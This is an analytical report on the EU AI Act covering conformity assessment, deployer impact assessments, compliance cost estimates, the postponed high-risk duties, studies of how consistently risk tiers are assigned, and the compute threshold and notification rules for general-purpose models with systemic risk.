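Conformity assessment checks that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management system and technical file against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to see the file at this stage. A substantial modification later requires a new assessment.

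Biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, so for now the lack of standards means they need a notified body.

AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I follows the procedure in the relevant product law, even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III. For example, a notified body that already assesses medical devices can also assess the AI in them if it meets certain conditions, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

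Providers of most Annex III systems must also register themselves and the system in the EU database. The entry for the hiring tool would include its instructions for use, so applicants and researchers should be able to look up its declared accuracy. The technical file stays private. Only authorities can see the entries for law enforcement and migration systems, and providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

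### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must produce a document of their own. As Smuha explains, Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment when public authorities use high-risk systems, or when any deployer uses one to evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The requirement also covers private companies that provide public services. A city council that ranks applicants with the hiring tool would therefore need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using it for the same purpose would not.

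The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It can refer to its data protection impact assessment for anything already covered there.

In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for this assessment, which the AI Office developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the market surveillance authority. They must complete the assessment before using the system and update it if relevant details change. The Commission is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027.

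### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its original proposal. It put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the system's user €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

The supporting study, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated the cost at about €29,000 for a system of the same value. That figure includes human oversight and assumes the developer does none of the required work already. The Commission listed oversight separately and allowed for work that companies would do anyway. CEPS also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

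In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the CEPS figures to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, which is close to the upper estimate for a new quality management system plus a year's maintenance. The CEPS researchers replied that the costs apply only to high-risk systems, and that only companies starting from nothing would pay them in full. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

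The estimates differ mainly in what they count and how much of the required work they assume a company already does. By the CEPS figures, a start-up with a single €170,000 AI system and no quality management system could spend more on compliance than on the AI system. A medical device maker that already has a quality management system would pay far less, and a company with twenty AI products could spread the fixed cost across all of them.

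None of these figures reflects the final law. The legislators later added the fundamental rights impact assessment and the exemptions in Article 6(3), and the Omnibus has since reduced some of the paperwork for smaller firms. The Omnibus recitals describe the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" but do not quantify it. Better estimates will probably not be available until providers have been through the process.

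### Why the duties were postponed

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original request and set a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service, only the standard on quality management had been published, and the others were still in development. That standard helps a company organise its compliance work but does not specify how to test a hiring tool.

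The case for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to guess what the requirements meant, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. Many countries had also not yet set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act relies on. The legislators concluded that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

Opponents of the delay can point out that harmonised standards are voluntary, and that under EU product law, providers and authorities should be able to judge compliance without them. AESIA published its guides in December 2025, so providers already had detailed advice. The delay also disadvantages the people these systems assess. A job applicant, for example, must wait another 16 months for the protection of the high-risk rules, and longer if the employer uses an older tool that is still exempt. The EU's data protection authorities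 raised concerns about the postponement in their joint opinion of January 2026.

The standards may also leave much unclear. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe how to choose and validate metrics, but to let providers decide which errors are acceptable. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) is more hopeful that a general principle could guide the choice of an accuracy level, but acknowledges that useful criteria are hard to derive for such varied systems.

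The argument for delay is strongest where a provider needs a notified body, because the provider cannot lawfully sell its system if none is available. The argument is weaker for tools like the one that ranks applicants, whose providers assess their own systems and could have begun with the Act's text and the Spanish guides. The same problem could return if the standards are late again. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply.

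## Do the tiers match real risks, and can people apply them consistently?

Critics of the risk tiers argue that people cannot reliably tell which tier a system belongs to, and that the tiers place heavy duties on some harmless systems and none on some harmful ones. Evidence on one complaint does not settle the other, because providers could agree on the tier of every system even if the list of high-risk uses were a poor guide to danger.

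### Do people reach the same answer?

The most direct test of consistency is to give several people the same system and compare their answers. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind while evaluating software that turns the Act into requirements for developers. They asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five considered a tool that ranks CVs high-risk. The experts disagreed about the other system, which analyses medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three considered it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell.

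The experts agreed on the system that Annex III describes almost word for word and disagreed about the scan tool, which it does not describe that closely. The researchers chose the scan tool because the fact that decides its tier is open to dispute, so some disagreement was likely. Two systems are also far too few to estimate how often experts disagree.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied a much larger group, all employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. They built a web tool that turns the classification rules into a decision tree, with definitions, worked examples, links to the legal text and an expert's contact details. Eleven employees each used it to classify a real AI system, such as software that detects fights in train camera footage, while at least two researchers observed. Another 67 then used the tool unobserved, and the researchers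 analysed their clicks and questionnaire answers.

Ten of the eleven observed employees answered follow-up questions, and half agreed that they felt confident using the tool to classify a system without help. Of the 67 unobserved users, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine people said they had trouble deciding whether EU product law covers their system and requires a third-party assessment. To decide this, an employee has to know which of some 20 laws applies and what it requires for that product. Experience with product law can mislead employees, because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "safety component" differently.

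The researchers also found that when the tool asked about prohibited practices, several employees considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often chose the wrong tier as a result. This mistake is now harder to correct with a simple rule, because the new ban on non-consensual sexual images requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured users' experience and confidence more than whether their classifications were correct. They did not publish an error rate, and because the employees classified different systems, the results cannot show how often two people would agree. Some of the 46 users who reported no difficulty may have misread a definition without noticing. All the participants also had the tool's help, which a small firm working from the legal text would not have.

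The study suggests that definitions, examples and access to an expert would help. Users opened the definitions and examples most often, and found references to the legal text least useful. Only six of the 67 looked up the expert's contact details, yet in the questionnaire users gave having an expert available the highest rating. The employees did not have the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, which contain many worked examples.

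### How many systems are high-risk or unclear?

An earlier study found much more uncertainty, but it tested a draft of the law. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in company departments such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. It classified 19 (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and thought one might be prohibited. The classification of the remaining 42 (40%) was unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's forecast of 5% to 15%.

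These figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the analysis did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), and some results were unclear partly because the systems were not described in enough detail. The Commission has since addressed some of the doubts. In accounting and finance, for example, seven of the ten systems were unclear. One general source of doubt was whether a company that looks for money laundering is acting for the police, and under the draft guidelines it is not.

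The newest large study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covers 628 German AI start-ups. The institute used language models and human reviewers to classify products from their public descriptions, but could not place 69 of the companies. It classified 25.4% of the other 559 as high-risk, 26.3% as subject only to transparency duties, and 48.3% as low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's forecast does not apply to German AI start-ups.

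The data are not enough to support that conclusion. The Commission forecast the share of AI systems that would be high-risk, whereas the institute counted companies and classified each by its riskiest product. The start-ups had 2,451 AI use cases, or about four each. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one high-risk use case, high-risk uses would make up less than 6% of the total. The true share could be much higher, but the published figures do not show that it exceeds 15%. The institute also did not account for the Article 6(3) exemptions, which would lower the count.

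The 69 unplaced companies show how much a tier can depend on context. One sold software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will perform. The software could be high-risk if it has a safety function in a regulated product or in critical infrastructure, but the company's website did not give enough detail to tell. The company presumably knows, so a study based on websites will find more unclear cases than providers face.

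### Where language models go wrong

Companies may want to use AI to classify their systems. In the start-up study, five language models voted on each company's tier, and human reviewers then checked the result. The models' answer matched the reviewers' final decision for 501 of the 559 companies, or 89.6%. Of the 58 errors, 49 placed a low-risk company in the high-risk tier. The models did not miss any company that the reviewers considered high-risk.

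The last result may be too favorable. The reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own and may have accepted some too easily, and excluding the unclear cases made the task easier. Current models may do better, because they are much more capable than the five tested, which all date from early 2025 or before.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) shows errors at a different boundary. The researchers had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four tiers. They then asked a smaller model, which could look up the Act's articles, to name each system's tier. Their "limited risk" tier roughly covers systems with transparency duties. In the table, precision is the share of the model's answers for a tier that were right, recall is the share of that tier's systems that the model identified, and F1 combines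 the two.

| Tier | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems and chose the limited-risk tier far too often. This may be partly due to the benchmark. Davvetas and colleagues defined limited risk by Articles 10 and 50, but Article 10 sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also treated the tier that the first model had been told to write about as the correct answer, and no panel of lawyers confirmed these answers.

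In both tests, when the models made mistakes, they mostly chose too strict a tier. Such mistakes lead a provider to do unnecessary work or decide not to launch a product, but choosing too lenient a tier would be worse for the people a system affects.

Specialised AI assistants do not necessarily give better advice about the Act than off-the-shelf ones. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the Act. Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently outperformed the three off-the-shelf ones.

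### Do the tiers measure risk?

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. But Annex III covers systems based on their intended purpose, regardless of how likely or severe the harm is. Critics therefore argue that the Act regulates categories rather than risks.

The technology industry association CCIA has promoted a study by the law professor Martin Ebers that makes this argument, and has warned lawmakers elsewhere not to copy the Act without careful thought. CCIA's members have an interest in lighter rules, but the argument should still be judged on its merits. Ebers notes the Commission's 2021 acknowledgment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added more uses to the list with little explanation. He also objects that the Act does not weigh a system's benefits against its risks, as EU law on medical devices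 does.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, offer a more favourable reading. They begin with the usual formula for expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each possible harm, P(E), by its severity, s(E), and adds the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act puts severity first, rather than multiplying severity by probability to get an expected risk. The legislators chose uses that could seriously interfere with people's rights, and probability matters only later, when a provider asks whether Article 6(3) exempts its system. Ranking by expected risk can put minor harms ahead of severe ones. A harm with a severity of 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 uses has an expected risk of 0.1, while a harm with a severity of 1 that occurs in half of all uses has an expected risk of 0.5, so a regulator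 using expected risk would deal with the minor harm first.

This explains the list better than the formula does, but it fits the exemptions only loosely, because they depend on what a system does rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

Gasiola and colleagues also answer part of the objection about benefits. They argue that the legislators weighed harms against legitimate purposes when they wrote the rules. The medical and safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition at work is one example. But their answer describes a method the legislators could have followed and doesn't supply the missing evidence. The Commission has never published a method for calculating these risks.

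A deeper difficulty is that much of what the Act protects has no natural unit of measurement. An EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but few people would put a price on a fair trial or free expression. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights, which avoids having to price them.

#### The case for a fixed list

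The main advantage of a list is predictability. A start-up can find out whether its planned product is high-risk before it has any users or any data on how often the product causes harm. Some harms are also so rare that even a large company could not measure their probability.

A list is also harder to manipulate. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the risk calculation that gives the lowest figure. For example, a provider could collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. If every system's tier depended on such an estimate, providers would have many more opportunities to do this. Under the present rules, they can still describe a system's purpose selectively or claim an exemption that does not apply.

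The Act also allows the list to be corrected where it is too broad or too narrow. Some systems that fall under the list are exempt, and the Commission can amend it. When the Commission adds a use, it must consider the systems' benefits as well as their risks. But under Article 7, it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed.

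#### A listed system that does little harm

Software that finds duplicate files, an example critics often cite, can fall under Annex III merely because someone uses it in a listed field. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks largely deals with that case, though some paperwork remains.

Shift-planning tools are harder to classify. The appliedAI Institute for Europe explains that a tool may be low-risk if it plans shifts from neutral information, such as the expected number of customers, but can become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Suppose a café's software learns which employees work fastest and gives them the busy Saturday shifts. It allocates work according to individual behaviour, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. It also evaluates people's performance, so it counts as profiling and cannot be exempt.

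If everyone's pay and hours stay the same, the worst likely result is an unpopular shift. The critics are right that the high-risk tier is excessive here. The Act lets the provider consider the system's purpose when meeting the requirements, so testing can be simpler than for a tool that dismisses workers, but the provider must still complete the whole high-risk procedure.

The provider's best defence is that it can predict this outcome and leave the feature out. One reason to keep the use on the list, though, is that another employer might use the same software to give slower workers fewer hours, and those workers could lose much of their income. The provider may not know which kind of employer will buy the software.

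#### An unlisted system that does harm

Gasiola and colleagues use social media to show how small harms add up. One post may have almost no effect on a user's mental health, but many posts together may harm it. A system that chooses posts to keep people watching is not on the high-risk list unless its provider intends it to influence votes or serve another listed purpose.

Suppose the chance that any one post contributes to a serious problem is one in a million, and a user sees 200 posts a day. Over a year that is 73,000 posts. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such problem is

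1 − (1 − 0.000001)^73,000 ≈ 7%

In this invented example, about 700,000 of the feed's ten million users would be affected each year, so a system that looks very safe per post can look dangerous over a year. Annex III does not capture this kind of harm because it lists purposes, and the feed's purpose is only to recommend posts.

Defenders of the Act can reply that the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, including those from their recommendation systems. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation could also apply in extreme cases. But neither rule would necessarily cover a smaller app whose designers simply want people to keep scrolling.

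The Commission could not close this gap by itself, because recommending entertainment is outside all eight areas. The legislators would have to amend the Act, as they did to ban non-consensual sexual images, and that ban took effect more than two years after the Act entered into force. Until they do, authorities cannot move an unlisted system into the high-risk tier, however much harm it does. A provider, however, can take a listed system out of the tier by relying on an exemption.

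## When does a general-purpose model count as posing systemic risk?

For general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the strictest duties depend on whether the model poses systemic risk rather than on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights.

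A provider has to determine whether its model is a GPAI model and, if so, whether it is one of the most capable. Both assessments start with how much computation the training takes, which a developer can estimate before the model exists.

### Which models are general-purpose

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission set its threshold for GPAI models at 10^23 FLOP. It started from recital 98 of the Act, which says that a model with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and a large amount of training data should count as general. It then estimated the training computation of eight widely used models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

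*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes an earlier proposal that put the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after concluding that several of the smaller models among its examples, trained by academic groups and non-profits purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. The Commission says a model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather is not a GPAI model, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A versatile model below the threshold can still be a GPAI model. When the guidelines came out, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

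The law firm update Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) is probably describing the 2025 version of the guidelines rather than a newer one, although it dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the publication date as 18 July 2025, exactly a year before the second of those dates. The law firm's update also reports the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 version.

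### Two routes to the label

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the legislators meant this threshold to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. *Recital 111* calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it.

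The second route allows the Commission to designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use;
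- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others before deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

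If a model trained with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as the leading models, then by the wording of Article 51 it has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. But the European Commission says in its guidelines that, until it adopts further criteria, only the computation thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The provider therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission, and in practice the model is classified as posing systemic risk only if the Commission notices it and designates it.

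### Estimating the computation

For many language models, a provider can estimate training computation, C, from the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 comes from the way training works. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. It then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model with 400 billion parameters and one with 70 billion fall on opposite sides of the threshold:

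6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not move either model across the threshold.

The formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra amount that long texts require, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against Llama 3.1 405B, a model about the size of the larger one above. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

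Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters of models that use just part of their network for each token. If the model with 400 billion parameters used 40 billion per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak for 65 days, perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates, so that the Commission can investigate any discrepancy.

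#### What the total includes

The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative computation, so the first training run is only part of the total. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes later fine-tuning, the training of any existing model whose parameters the provider reuses, and the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly accessible. Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training.

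They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 3 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the smaller model's total to 8.7 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Including the larger model's training would raise the total to about 4.5 × 10^25.

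The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the provider discards some of that data. If the larger model generated 6 trillion tokens and the provider kept only the best half, the smaller model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act would presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have to report its estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and how it arrived at that figure, before training the model.

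The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep tracking the model's total training compute. Further training, even after release, adds to that total, and another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would bring it to the threshold.

An early notification gives the Commission advance notice of a large model but little information about what the model will be able to do. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest notification in three stages, with a first notice when the developer commits the computing capacity, a fuller one after training and another once the model is final. The Act requires only the first notification, though providers of the most capable models have separate duties to report on safety.

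If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start when it informs the provider.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI model providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for GPAI and for systemic risk.

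### Contesting the label

A provider can argue in its notification that its model should be an exception and not be classified as posing systemic risk. The provider has to prove that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing that risk.

The provider's obvious argument is that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests. Suppose poor training data left the 400-billion-parameter model far behind the leading ones. Its provider could submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and details of the model's design and data. The European Commission then considers whether this evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, given how far the model exceeds the threshold.

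Safeguards are not a valid argument against classifying a model as posing systemic risk. A filter that blocks questions about making weapons may reduce a risk, but in the Commission's view the model still poses that risk and the provider still has to manage it. If adding safeguards could remove the classification, the provider would no longer have to test whether they work.

The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond.

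A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a model received the systemic-risk label because of its training computation, the provider can present its arguments with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. Article 52 gives this provider no express way to have the label removed later, even if the model was a leader in 2025 and is ordinary by 2027.

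The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Training the 400-billion-parameter model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the same formula means training it on about 5 trillion more tokens. A software firm that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of legal contracts uses 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the threshold.

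A company that uses more than a third of the original computation to modify a model with systemic risk takes on the duties for the most capable models, because the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The company must also notify the Commission.

The European Commission made the rule relative because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. With a fixed threshold, the same modification could exceed the limit in a larger model but not in a smaller one.

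If the company modifying a model does not know how much computation the original training took and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other GPAI model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the normal limit is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 60 times the fallback figure. If a developer publishes its model's size and the number of training tokens, its customers can use the formula to estimate the computation and do not need the fallback.

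The rule's main weakness is that it measures how much computation a modification uses, not what the modification does. Someone might use a tiny fraction of the original computation to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Because the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could argue that a small but dangerous modification makes someone a provider. However, a company that relied on the published figure would have good reason to object.

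### How many models are above the threshold?

Outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP, because many developers do not publish their training computation. Epoch AI examines releases from the large developers, then searches public leaderboards for other models that score at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above that threshold, such as the original GPT-4. This search only identifies candidates, since a newer model may reach the same score with less computation.

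Models far above the threshold are also becoming common. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (both 90% confidence intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models crossing the threshold will rise each year. Other forecasts are much less certain. Erben and colleagues projected the number above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

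Even the lowest figure in the 2028 forecast far exceeds the number of leading models from a handful of companies. Most models above the threshold will by then be well behind the best, although the Act reserves the systemic-risk label for models that match the most advanced.

### Is computation a good measure?

The usual objection to a fixed threshold is that better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Erben and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as examples. The threshold will therefore miss more and more models that are as capable as those it originally caught.

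Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the leading models has to rise, because the computation used to train the largest models has been growing four- to five-fold a year. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the second interpretation, and the Commission says it does not regard them as a fixed level. But a model that could help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears. Erben and colleagues reply that society can adapt in the meantime, for example by using AI to defend against the same threat. Society will be able to adapt to some risks better than others.

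Distillation is harder to defend against, as the example of the two models shows. A provider can spend 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model, use it to teach a smaller one and sell the smaller one without the systemic-risk label. The Commission's exclusion has a practical reason, because a developer that distils another company's model may be unable to find out how much computation went into it. The exclusion makes less sense when the same company trained both models and knows the figure. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that any detailed counting rule encourages developers to design models that satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose.

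The threshold also doesn't count computation that a model uses after release. Many models now produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when given more time. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in capability. Erben and colleagues consider an extreme case in which developers keep reusing the same base models and improve them with techniques that need little compute. That would make a training threshold useless, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this happening.

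Finally, computation has no direct link to harm. It predicts general capability, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between capability and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". A specialised model for designing proteins might be more dangerous than a large chatbot, but Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot designate the protein model if it is not general-purpose.

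Erben and colleagues still conclude that training computation is the best early indicator. A developer can calculate it in advance and others can partly check it, whereas a benchmark score requires a finished model and a user count requires a released one. The threshold also excludes most small developers, because only well-funded organisations can afford training on this scale.

Defenders of the threshold add that it creates only a presumption, so it does not have to be perfect. This argument is more convincing for models above the threshold, because a provider that wants to contest the classification has good reason to present evidence against it. The AI Office has to find out for itself whether a model below the threshold is as capable as the leading ones, since the provider has no reason to volunteer that information.

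### Proposals to change the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They believe the label should apply to the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which the AI Office could examine properly, rather than to a growing number of older ones. The 400-billion-parameter model would then fall below the threshold.

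Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The number stays manageable, but a competitor's announcement could change the classification of a developer's own model. Erben and colleagues also point out that leading companies could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and that the method still doesn't account for more efficient training.

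Other proposals would rely less on computation. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies by outside experts, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Another covers how to identify high-impact capabilities directly. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines safety tests, and *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses which models count as general-purpose in the first place. A further study proposes judging whether a modified model is a new one by changes in its behaviour, which could address the main weakness of the one-third rule. None of the studies represents the Commission's position.

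The sixth study proposes the number of people who use a model as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This indicator would suit harms that depend on scale, such as a small political bias in a chatbot that half a country uses. It would work badly as an early warning, because a model has no users until its release. It could also miss a model with few users that gives one of them dangerous help. The number of users is therefore more useful for designating models already on the market than as a replacement for the threshold.

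The legislators did not change the threshold in the AI Omnibus, and the Commission has not changed it so far either. It is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Raising it would free some providers from the duties for the most capable models, but the Commission could still designate individual models below the new threshold as posing systemic risk.

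## What must developers record about a model and its performance?

Every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model has the same four basic duties, unless the model is open-source. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
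- give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

The training summary is the only one of these that the provider must publish. The provider can keep the technical documentation on its servers until an authority requests it. But Mätzler writes that the AI Office's first requests for information show that it expects providers to have drafted the documentation already.

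### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a free licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it. They must also publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use.

Developers who release a model openly still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. According to Recital 104 of the Act, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright. Someone who downloads a model gets billions of numbers and cannot tell from them which books or websites it was trained on.

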